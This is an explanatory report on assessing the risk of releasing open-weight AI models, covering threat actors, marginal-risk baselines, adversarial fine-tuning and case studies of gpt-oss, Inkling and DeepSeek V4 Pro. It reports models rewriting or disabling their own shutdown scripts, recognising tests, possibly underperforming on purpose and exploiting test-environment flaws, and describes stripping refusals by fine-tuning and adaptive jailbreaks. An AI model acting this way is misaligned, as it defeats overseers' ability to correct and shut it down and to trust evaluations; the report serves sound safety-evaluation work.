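When a model's weights are open, a professional team can remove its safeguards and upload the altered version for ordinary users to download. A developer therefore cannot dismiss a threat just because the people most likely to carry it out lack the skill to alter a model themselves.

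*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes a more detailed description of threat actors. Its taxonomy covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and rates an actor on six attributes, each with four or five tiers. Zhang's two examples are a radicalised biology researcher working alone and a criminal group of five who want money quickly.

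| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Lone researcher | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | Prompts a model through an existing interface | Achieves what the field thought impossible | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Knowledge of the subject | None | Intuitive mastery | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Organisation | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 people or more | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
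| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large facilities for long-term use | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The researcher and the criminals could both be labeled "moderately capable," but they call for different tests. The researcher already knows the biology, so testers would learn little about how much the model helps from a quiz on biological facts, and more from a test of planning over many steps. The criminals lack knowledge about targets, so testers should check whether the model supplies it.

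Developers' own descriptions of the attacker are much less consistent. Zhang compared the safety policies of twelve companies in April 2026. The start-up Magic specified a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others used phrases such as "low-skilled" without defining them, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia did not describe any actor. Most major developers of open-weight models, including DeepSeek, had not published such descriptions. If two companies assume different attackers, their estimates of added risk are not comparable because, as Zhang points out, each is measured from a different baseline.

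The taxonomy still needs testing. Zhang rates the lone researcher's technical skill at the second tier, the ability to run one's own copy of a model, but describes the researcher as having little experience beyond consumer chatbots, which fits the first tier. If the tiers are hard to apply to an invented person, two assessors may well disagree about a real one. The ratings also cover what actors can do themselves, so a developer of open weights has to also consider what those actors could download from someone more skilled.

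### Why an open model reaches a danger threshold sooner

Once the developer has described the actors, it has to combine that description with everything else that affects the danger. Tse and colleagues use four dimensions:

- Deployment environment: where people run the model, for what purpose, and under what rules and oversight.
- Threat source: who or what could set off the harm, from malicious users to operating errors and faults in the model.
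- Enabling capability: the skills that make the harm possible, especially any skill without which the plan would fail. For open weights this means the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of the model by fine-tuning it.
- Societal resilience: how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

The first three determine how much danger a release creates, and resilience determines how much danger a society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the danger exceeds that limit. Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgement and give no formula, so two careful developers could reach different conclusions from the same facts.

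They also argue that an open model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower measured capability than a closed one. For illustration, suppose 1,000 people a year try to use a closed model for a certain kind of attack, and its operator stops 90% of them. If the model enables 10% of the remaining 100 to succeed, there are ten attacks. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody stops the other 900, so a much weaker model that enables only 1% of all 1,000 to succeed would also lead to ten attacks. If publication attracts more attackers, an even weaker model would be enough.

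The size of the difference depends on how good the closed model's safeguards are. If the operator stops only half of the attempts, the open model matches the closed one at a success rate of 5%. Tse and colleagues accept that the contrast is less clear in practice, and they do not say how much lower the threshold should be. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* advises leaving a margin of safety, especially for open weights, and gives the example of setting the threshold halfway to the level of a human expert.

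A developer should also avoid counting the same danger twice. If testers removed the model's refusals before measuring what it can do, the result already includes the risk that users will remove them, and the developer should not also lower the threshold for that risk. Wider access and the lack of monitoring still justify a lower threshold.

Resilience is probably the hardest dimension to estimate. For biological attacks, it includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting outbreaks early and stockpiling vaccines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete evidence about how well such measures work against harms from AI. Tse and colleagues add that open models can make a society more resilient by giving defenders better tools, but only if defences improve and spread faster than attackers gain from the same models. They also tie the threshold to the society that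 receives the model, but published weights reach every society at once, and a country with weak hospitals and old software may be unable to absorb harm that a richer one could. The framework does not say which society the threshold should be based on.

### Choosing the baseline

Every estimate of marginal risk needs a baseline against which the developer compares the release. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists several: human performance on the same task, the state of the world at an earlier date, and the company's own previous model. Some companies use their competitors' models.

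*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two kinds of baseline for measuring the risk a new model adds. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI, for example by assuming the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. A new model may add a great deal of risk over a pre-AI baseline but almost none over a post-AI one, and the paper found that developers' policies do not consistently specify which baseline they use.

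*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows how to use a pre-AI baseline. The researchers break a scenario into separate quantities and estimate each one for a world without language models, using historical frequencies, past cases and expert advice. They then estimate how much risk the models add. The method works less well for scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system, because that risk has no pre-AI equivalent to serve as a baseline.

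The estimate should be an absolute increase, such as extra deaths or attacks a year, rather than a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5% rise in fatal heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in fatal shark attacks. *Responsible Scaling*, a review of Anthropic's safety policy by the think tank IAPS, also recommends thresholds based on absolute risk above a stated baseline.

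### How small additions accumulate

The main objection to judging releases by their marginal risk is that each one can look harmless compared with the one before it while the total risk keeps growing. Critics call this the "boiling frog" problem, after the story of a frog that does not notice its water slowly heating up.

In a hypothetical example, a country suffers 20 serious cyberattacks a year before anyone publishes a capable open model. Developers agree that a new release may add at most five attacks a year compared with the open models already available. Ten models follow, each adding three attacks a year.

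| Release | Attacks a year afterwards | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first | 20 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 23 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 26 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 35 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 50 | 3 | 30 |

Every developer has kept to the rule, but the number of attacks has more than doubled. The total increase is six times what the rule allows for one release. If the ten models come from ten companies, no company has reason to think it caused the problem.

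Competition can make this worse. According to GovAI, some companies' policies allow them to weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that companies could go further, each behaving recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the concept altogether as an excuse for building dangerous systems. Its example is a virus laboratory whose poor security creates a 1% chance of a pandemic every month. The existence of other careless laboratories would hardly make that acceptable. A commenter used an example of three developers to dispute the idea that, with only three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total.

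A developer's marginal risk can be small even when its own chance of causing a catastrophe is high. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing the same catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is 99.2%, and without one of the developers it would still be 96%. Each developer's marginal risk is therefore only 3.2 percentage points. The effect can be even stronger with open weights. If two companies publish equally dangerous models on the same day, either can truthfully say that withholding its own would have changed little.

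This is a strong argument against using marginal risk as the only test. The measure is still useful, because a developer deciding whether to publish needs to know what difference the decision will make.

### A fixed baseline, regular reviews and a shared record

One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. If the developers in the example had measured every release against the original 20 attacks, the second model would have brought the increase to six, above the limit of five, and the rule would have blocked its release.

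But a fixed baseline becomes harder to use as it ages. After a few years, nobody can tell how many attacks there would have been without AI, because software, defences and criminals will have changed for other reasons too. A fixed baseline also favours whoever publishes first, which would give companies a reason to hurry. In the example, the first model accounts for three of the five permitted attacks, so the second developer has to hold back a model that adds no more attacks than the first did.

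Some industries avoid the problem by limiting the total risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Most AI companies instead set limits on what a model can do, which is only a rough substitute for the likelihood and severity of harm. European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones. This prevents gradual increases in risk, but it suits trains better than open models, because a new train often replaces an old one, while earlier open models remain in use after a new one is released.

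Tse and colleagues propose that developers periodically review whether the growth in capabilities across successive releases has changed the appropriate threshold. This is more flexible than a fixed baseline and can account for better defences.

Its weakness is that several models can be released between reviews. If the models in the example came out every two months and developers reviewed the rule once a year, six releases would add 18 attacks before the first review. Developers could then tighten the rule for later models but could not recall those six. Tse and colleagues do not say how often to review the rule or what result should change the threshold. Without a figure fixed in advance, reviewers might also come to regard 38 attacks a year as normal.

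A third remedy is to record how much risk each release adds, so that the total stays visible even when the releases come from different companies. Someone would have to keep the record and persuade competitors to report to it. The companies would also have to agree on which actors and baseline to use, or the entries would not be comparable.

The number of models is another obstacle. People have published thousands of open models and altered versions of them, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls evaluating them all a major unsolved challenge. Tests that include tampering are especially expensive because testers have to retrain each model. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face already struggle to find models that break their rules.

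Adding up the entries in even a complete record would not give the total risk, because the risks overlap. Adding the three developers' 80% risks would give an impossible 240%, and adding their marginal risks would give less than 10%. For each type of threat, a more practical record might list only the most dangerous capability that anyone can download and the release that last raised it. It would miss models that increase the risk in other ways, such as by being small enough to run on a laptop, but a small team could keep it up to date.

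### Releases that add nothing

A rule based only on the total can also go wrong. Suppose the example included an eleventh model with the same abilities as the tenth and no easier to run or alter. It would fail because it is 30 attacks above the fixed baseline. But attackers can already download the tenth model, so blocking the eleventh would prevent no attacks and would only deprive users of whatever it does better, such as handling a neglected language or helping defenders. Tse and colleagues accept that a model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere.

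An existing model lowers the added risk of a release only if people who would misuse the new model could misuse the existing one instead. Open models trail the closed frontier, so a closed model with the same capabilities usually exists already, but its operator can block misuse. If developers counted that model as a full alternative, nearly every open release would appear to add no risk. The fair comparison is with what an attacker could get from the closed model in practice, including through known ways around its safeguards.

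A developer can guard against both errors by reporting how much risk the release adds to the alternatives available today, and how far the release and those alternatives together exceed a fixed, dated baseline. For the eleventh model, these figures would be zero and 30. Adding no risk is a reason not to block this model, but a total 30 above the baseline is a reason to strengthen defences and to be stricter with the next model that would raise the total.

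## Testing a model with its safeguards removed

To estimate the added risk of a release, a developer needs to know what people could do with the weights. Ordinary safety tests do not measure this, because testers usually run the model as the developer ships it, with its refusals intact and sometimes with outside filters on. Someone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals, run the model without the filters, and train it further in whatever skill they want.

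### Why a test of the shipped model gives only a lower bound

A model can score very differently once its safeguards are removed. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published in August 2025, on long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The version with its safety training scored about 0% because it refused to answer, so its score did not measure its knowledge. Human experts score roughly 20%. After the researchers trained away the refusals and trained the model further in biology, it scored higher than the experts.

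A score for the shipped model is therefore a lower bound on what a downloader can get from it.

For this reason, guidance recommends that developers test models without outside filters. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, reports that DeepSeek now requires a test without guardrails before it publishes the weights of certain models. The rule covers models that match or beat the strongest open-weight models in a risk area but remain below the frontier. DeepSeek's evaluators assess what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in each release channel reduce the risk enough. When users can download the weights, the evaluators cannot count DeepSeek's server-side filters among those safeguards.

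Someone who downloads a model can leave out its filters and also train it further to remove its refusals. In an adversarial fine-tuning test, testers do the same to find out what the model can do without its refusals. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* recommends such tests because refusals are not a durable safeguard.

Even this kind of test gives a lower bound, because another team might have better data, tools or ideas. Zhang cites David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. More effort brings the measured result closer to the true limit, so a reader needs to know how hard the testers tried.

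### How much the results change

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation FAR.AI proposed a measure called the safety gap. They estimate a model's "effective dangerous capability" by multiplying how often it complies with dangerous requests by how accurately it answers questions on related subjects. The safety gap is the difference between this figure for the shipped model and for the same model without its safeguards.

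In a hypothetical example, a small and a large model each comply with 5% of dangerous requests before testers remove their safeguards and 95% afterward. The small model answers 40% of the knowledge questions correctly, and the large one answers 80%.

| Model | Accuracy | Effective capability as shipped | Effective capability without safeguards | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 2% | 38% | 36 points |
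| Large | 80% | 4% | 76% | 72 points |

As shipped, the two models look almost equally harmless. Once the safeguards are gone, the large one is twice as dangerous by this measure.

Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They tested Meta's Llama 3 at sizes from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 from 0.5 billion to 72 billion, and the safety gap widened with model size. A developer therefore cannot assume that a large model is safe to publish because a smaller one from the same family passed.

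The toolkit uses 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks to measure compliance, and nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions on related subjects to measure knowledge. For the multiple-choice questions, it checks which of the four answers the model gives the highest probability, so refusals don't lower the knowledge score. One of the team's main results came from fine-tuning on only 51 examples, which suggests that the amount of data needed is no obstacle for an attacker.

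People can also weaken a model's refusals by accident, even by training it on harmless data. A company might do this while adapting a model for its customers and then offer the result to the public. The toolkit includes harmless training data so that testers can check for this too.

The team acknowledges that this measure is rough. Nobody has published a benchmark of realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. Answering multiple-choice questions is also much easier than carrying out an attack. Random guessing gets about 25% of the questions right, so a model that answers every question but knows nothing about the subject would still appear to have some dangerous capability.

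The toolkit is also limited by model size. Its 2025 version could remove the safeguards from models with up to about 300 billion parameters on a single server with eight chips. At the usual precision, the weights of a model that size take up about 600 gigabytes, well under half the size of Kimi K3's.

A model needs such tests even if its safeguards are designed to resist removal. Che, Casper, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, found that people could easily undo safeguards of this kind. They recommend using tampering to assess important models before deployment, and released 64 models so that others can study why some methods of suppressing a capability withstand tampering better than others.

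### Planning the test

Zhang recommends that testers write down which attacker they have in mind before they start, as medical researchers do with the plan of a trial. Otherwise a developer could look at the results first and then choose an attacker weak enough to make them look reassuring.

Testers also have to choose which risk areas to cover. OpenAI tested biology and cybersecurity but left out self-improvement, the third area its safety framework tracks, because gpt-oss was far from the danger threshold there and extra training was unlikely to change that. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. A developer that omits an area should give a reason that others can check, as OpenAI did.

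How much effort testers should make depends on the attacker they assume. Wallace and colleagues assumed a team with machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch. This standard is demanding but sensible for open weights, because less skilled people can download what such a team produces. It does not cover an attacker with the resources of a major developer.

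The model also needs what a real attacker would give it, such as a web browser, a command line and several attempts at each task. In OpenAI's experience, a browser substantially improves results in biology. But a browser can also let a model look up the answers, so OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions to its cyber tasks. Concordia AI checked its test logs for such shortcuts and found that the DeepSeek model sometimes searched for answers or exploited flaws in the test environment. If testers miss these shortcuts, they will overestimate the model's skill.

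The choice of comparison models depends on the baseline the developer has chosen. Ideally, the testers would remove the safeguards from all the models and put equal effort into training each one, but this multiplies the work. If they train only their own model, they should state in which direction this is likely to bias the comparison.

Finally, the developer should decide in advance what will trigger a retest:

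- The weights change after the test. OpenAI tested a near-final version of gpt-oss and expected the released one to have similar capabilities, but a larger change would need new measurements.
- New tools or training methods could draw more out of the same weights.
- A stronger open-weight model appears before publication and changes the comparison.
- The developer moves to a larger model, or its models come closer to the frontier.

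Developers can still use a retest after publication to warn defenders and correct the baseline for the next release. Thinking Machines says its approach will have to change as its models near the frontier. It plans to publish stop conditions but has not said what they will be.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models OpenAI published. They first trained a version that refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. Then they trained the model further in biology and cybersecurity, using OpenAI's best methods.

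For biology, they compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 trained to comply with requests. They used this version to approximate what an attacker could get from o3 by tricking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless parts.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models |
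|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that textbooks rarely cover | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long-form questions on creating a threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |

The fine-tuned model still fell short of human experts at debugging protocols, even though the team had created extra training data for that skill. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

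For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. The extra training raised the score by less than the margin of error, and o3 still did better. In five simulated networks, no model completed any task without hints.

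There was little to gain from removing refusals in this area, because the original model had never refused the cyber tests. Most of its failures came from weaknesses that affect any long task, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches.

OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" danger level, which a model reaches in biology if it meaningfully helps novices create known threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might make slightly more biological capability available but would not significantly advance the frontier. These results, along with other evidence about threats and safeguards, contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

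The comparison with other open models probably overstates the risk that gpt-oss added, because the team did not fine-tune those models. Fine-tuning them might narrow or close the gap. This makes the finding of a small marginal risk more credible. But, as the team warned, the comparison does not rule out a gradual build-up of risk across releases.

OpenAI designed the study, ran most of it and had an interest in the outcome, but it published enough detail for others to criticise the design. The cyber results also come from a model from August 2025 and are weak evidence about newer ones. By the following summer, GLM-5.2 was completing a substantial part of AISI's 32-step network attack.

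### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Before publishing the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines assessed whether they would add material risk beyond that from existing open-weight models. It also considered whether their accessibility, suitability for customisation, or ability to handle images and sound would make a harmful capability easier to use.

The company's internal tests had three parts. The first tested whether the models had dangerous knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks and could apply it in realistic settings. The second covered direct requests for harmful content and tasks in which the models used tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio, to test whether the models could tell them apart. Without the harmless prompts, a model that refused everything would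 look perfectly safe. In all three parts, the results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse that broke the company's rules for the model.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including on suicide, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tested skills relevant to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
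- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model recognised tests.

According to Thinking Machines, the testers found no capability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow. Where they tested safeguards, they did not find Inkling's to be meaningfully weaker than those of other open models.

The company also trained variants of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran them through its tests on weapons and cyberattacks. The variants offered no help beyond what existing open-weight models already provided. The company concluded that publishing the models was unlikely to add material risk.

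The design covers more kinds of harm than OpenAI's, but outsiders can check much less of it. Thinking Machines published no scores, did not name the models it used for comparison, and did not state how much computing power the fine-tuning used. It describes training the variants to comply, but not training them in biology or hacking as OpenAI did. The study is therefore good evidence of what someone could do with the model by only removing the refusals, and weaker evidence of what a skilled team could do by also improving the model.

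### Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess the version of V4 Pro it had released on 13 August 2026. Concordia AI compared this version with the April version, with the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and with OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol. It tested the model with and without added guardrails.

It rated the model's dangerous capabilities below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five risk areas:

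- In cybersecurity, the model could help users find and exploit weaknesses, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.
- In biology, it beat human scores on some benchmarks and might help people with laboratory problems or with interpreting DNA and protein sequences.
- In chemistry, it had substantial knowledge but did not match the strongest models.
- Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than those of the April version. It avoided persuasion on harmful topics more often than before, though still clearly less often than the other models.
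- It had limited ability to copy or improve itself, or to act covertly over long periods.

One test for loss of control gave a more worrying result. The model worked on a computer that contained a script for shutting it down. To avoid being shut down, it rewrote the script in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.

Concordia AI also used adaptive jailbreaks, which are prompts that an attacker keeps adjusting until one gets past a model's refusals. These lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk area. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, most in biology. Anyone who downloads the model would have to add their own guardrails to get similar protection.

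With guardrails on, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. Concordia AI concludes that a less capable model can still be riskier to deploy if its safeguards are weak. Safeguard strength matters most for ordinary users and for companies that build products on the weights, and less for a determined attacker, who can remove even strong refusals.

Concordia AI's assessment went further than a test of the shipped service because it measured what the model does without outside filters and under hostile prompts. But Concordia AI worked through a service interface without access to the model's internals, and it did not test what the model could do after adversarial fine-tuning. V4 Pro ranked below other open models, but that could change if someone trained it in a dangerous skill.

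The findings also came too late to affect DeepSeek's decision to publish the weights. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, gives their publication date as 25 November, more than three months after DeepSeek released the model. The findings can still be used to improve the next version, and companies that use this one can take them as a warning.

### Outside testers and the access they need

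An outside tester may notice things the developer missed and has less incentive to conclude that a model is safe. How much the tester can find depends on the access it gets.

| What the tester has | What the tester can measure | What the tester cannot measure |
|---|---|---|
| The public service | The hosted product, with whatever filters the developer uses | What a downloader could do with the weights |
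| A service without outside filters | The trained model's skills and refusals, including under jailbreaks | What further training would bring out |
| A fine-tuning service | The model after any training the provider allows | The effect of training the provider blocks, or of editing the weights directly |
| The weights | Anything a downloader could do | Whatever needs more hardware, data or skill than the tester has |

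Li Xiaojian, chief executive of the Beijing safety company Fangcun AI, argues in *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* (Global Times) that open-weight models allow closer outside scrutiny than closed ones. He is right once the weights are public. But before release, when outsiders' findings could still stop it, they depend on the developer for access, just as they do with a closed model.

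Tencent had two safety companies, Fangcun AI and Alice, assess its Hy4 model before publishing the weights, according to Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI*.

Independence also depends on how the assessor is paid and who controls the findings. DeepSeek paid for Concordia AI's assessment, but the parties agreed the fee in advance, and it did not depend on the results. DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings, and Concordia AI published them itself. These are good terms, and the unflattering result on shutdown suggests they worked.

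But Concordia AI has other ties to the companies involved. Báo Mới reports that it has formal cooperation agreements with DeepSeek, MiniMax and Huawei. It also wrote its risk framework with Z.AI, whose GLM-5.3 was one of the comparison models. An assessor that hopes for future work from a company may be reluctant to offend it, though these ties do not show bias. A developer can reduce the problem by using several testers and publishing all their reports.

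According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, Fangcun AI ran 34 evaluations of a different model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, through the public interface and received no money, free computing power or special access from DeepSeek. Fangcun AI was more independent than Concordia AI, but it had less control over how the model was set up and could not examine the effect of further training through the public interface.

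### Signs of too little effort

Testers who make too little effort may underestimate what the model can do. One sign of this is that the model still refuses some tasks in a test of its abilities, so Concordia AI checked its logs for refusals. Another is that scores were still rising when the training ended. The model may also have failed because of poor tools or a short time limit rather than a lack of skill.

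OpenAI's cyber study shows how hard this can be to judge. The model had trouble with tools and time limits, which suggests that a better set-up might have helped. It did not try to use its browser in 74% of attempts, and browsing helped in only 4%. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their set-up was simple and that other researchers have improved results by letting a model divide work among several copies of itself.

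On the other hand, the team tried several unrelated ways to improve the score, including more training and letting the model choose among possible next steps. None added more than four percentage points. Several independent methods reaching about the same level is better evidence of a real limit than one failed attempt.

Testers should also choose the number of attempts to suit the threat. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for weaknesses on a private machine might be able to make that many, but someone breaking into a live system would probably set off an alarm first.

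### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than in normal use. Concordia AI often saw signs that models recognised they were being tested, both in its test of resistance to shutdown and in another test of agents' behaviour. Faisal reports that these signs appeared in 80% of the shutdown test runs without guardrails.

Fangcun AI also found that V4.1 Flash-1017 often appeared to recognise that it was being tested. Researchers at Fudan University reported in November that leading Chinese and Western models, including some from DeepSeek and Meta, could recognise safety tests, according to dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026).

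It is hard to tell which way this distorts the shutdown result. A model might behave better because it recognises the test, which would make 40% too low. It might also treat the test as a puzzle and rewrite a script that it would leave alone in real work, which would make 40% too high. Concordia AI advises caution in interpreting the figure but does not correct it.

Small changes to the instructions can matter as much as recognition. The Straits Times reports that in Fangcun AI's tests, V4.1 Flash-1017 disabled the shutdown software in 39% of cases after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Anyone who quotes such a percentage should also describe the instructions used in the test.

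A model that recognizes a test of dangerous skills might also perform badly on purpose. Fine-tuning should make this less likely if it rewards success on the same kind of task, but it cannot rule it out. Testers can help readers by reporting how many runs showed signs of recognition and giving separate results for the runs that did not. If 80 of 100 runs show signs, those separate results rest on only 20 runs, which is limited evidence for a conclusion.

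### Scores at the ceiling or the floor

A benchmark stops being useful for comparing models once most of them do very well on it. Zhang notes that on OpenAI's test of practical biological knowledge, the best open and closed models all scored within five percentage points of the estimated expert level. A developer can't conclude from equal scores that its model adds no risk, because the benchmark may be too easy to show a difference.

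A benchmark can also be too hard. Every model scored zero without hints in OpenAI's simulated networks, so the result could not show whether some were closer to succeeding than others. Hints or partial credit for completed steps can reveal such differences.

For biology, OpenAI created a harder test from protocols that scientists had used in their own laboratories and nobody could find online. It kept 52 protocols, with three troubleshooting questions each, and asked 12 experts with doctorates to answer one question per protocol for comparison. OpenAI's gpt-oss beat the other open models most clearly on this test, a difference that the long-form questions had not shown.

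Harder questions still measure only part of the risk. Specialists can probe a model by hand, and trials with human volunteers can show whether people achieve more with the model than without it. Such trials take time and money, so a developer could reserve them for models that reach expert level on the cheaper tests.

### Comparison models that are out of date

The models used for comparison in a test can be out of date by the time the developer publishes its own model. Two of OpenAI's three open-weight comparison models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so its results cover only the third, DeepSeek R1-0528. Concordia AI compared V4 Pro with Kimi K3 in a late November report, and by 3 December Raschka was ranking the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro.

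Comparing a release with old models usually makes it look riskier than it is, because attackers already have stronger alternatives. An old test of the model itself can understate the risk if people have since found better tools or training methods for the same weights. The model may also have changed since the test. CAISI estimated that the V4 Pro it evaluated in April was about eight months behind the frontier, but that estimate does not apply to the version DeepSeek released in August.

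A developer can reduce these errors by repeating the comparison with the newest open-weight models shortly before publication, and by giving the version and test date of every model in the results. The developer needs to fine-tune its own model again only if the weights, tools or training methods have changed.

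## Safeguards that remain after publication

If tests show that a model is dangerous without its safeguards, its developer may want stronger ones before publishing. Most protections for closed models work only while the developer runs the model, so they don't help once the weights are public. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that there are few ways to defend an open-weight model and many ways to compromise it. The available safeguards differ mainly in how much work it takes to remove them.

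| Safeguard | How it works | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks and monitoring | The developer vets users and watches for abuse | Gone |
| Filters on the developer's servers | Separate programs screen requests and answers | Gone |
| Companion classifier | The developer publishes a screening model with the main one | Works only for people who choose to run it |
| Refusal training | The model learns to decline harmful requests | Stays until someone trains it away, which is easy |
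| Unlearning and tamper-resistant training | Extra training suppresses dangerous knowledge or makes a safeguard harder to remove | Outside testers have usually undone it within several hundred training steps |
| Training-data filtering | The model never sees the dangerous material | Resisted up to 10,000 training steps in one study, but users can supply the missing information |

### Companion classifiers

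Some developers publish safety classifiers for others to run alongside the main model, to screen requests and answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, is an open-weight classifier that applies rules written by whoever deploys it, so a games company and a hospital can use it with different rules.

Anyone who has the weights can leave the classifier out. Tse and colleagues say such tools still prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated users and give downstream developers a starting point for their own protection. The benefit can be large, as Concordia AI found when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without guardrails. A developer should therefore offer a classifier to the people who build products but ignore it when estimating what an attacker could do.

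### Why refusals are easy to remove

By the time developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests, it has already learned most of what it knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an explanation from Jain and colleagues (2023) of why this training is shallow. Fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and usually just adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them. For example, a model that has learned to refuse questions about a virus still knows the answers. A little more training can bring a hidden ability like this back.

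People have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Other models have weak safeguards even before anyone modifies them. TechInformed reports that when CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) or carry out offensive cyber operations.

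### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

In unlearning, a developer trains a finished model to do badly on a dangerous subject while keeping its other abilities. If this worked perfectly, removing the model's refusals would not matter, because the model would no longer have the dangerous knowledge.

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make removing a model's safeguards take about as much effort as retraining the whole model. In one common approach, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack achieves little.

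In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (August 2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues presented a method for making a model's safeguards harder to remove. They used it both to restrict knowledge relevant to weapons and to protect the model's refusals. They reported that it was the first to withstand the demanding attacks they had chosen, and concluded that progress on tamper resistance was possible.

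Four months later, Qi, Wei and colleagues published a re-examination of such claims. As O'Brien and colleagues summarise, the method resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model less fluent and damaged abilities it was supposed to leave alone. Che and colleagues reached similar conclusions in 2025. One likely reason is that developers train these methods against only a narrow range of simulated attacks, while a real attacker can try anything. The results also depend on small choices in how testers set up the attack. A team that tests its own defence may therefore honestly but wrongly conclude that it is durable. Tse and colleagues warn that the evaluation methods can mislead reviewers in this way.

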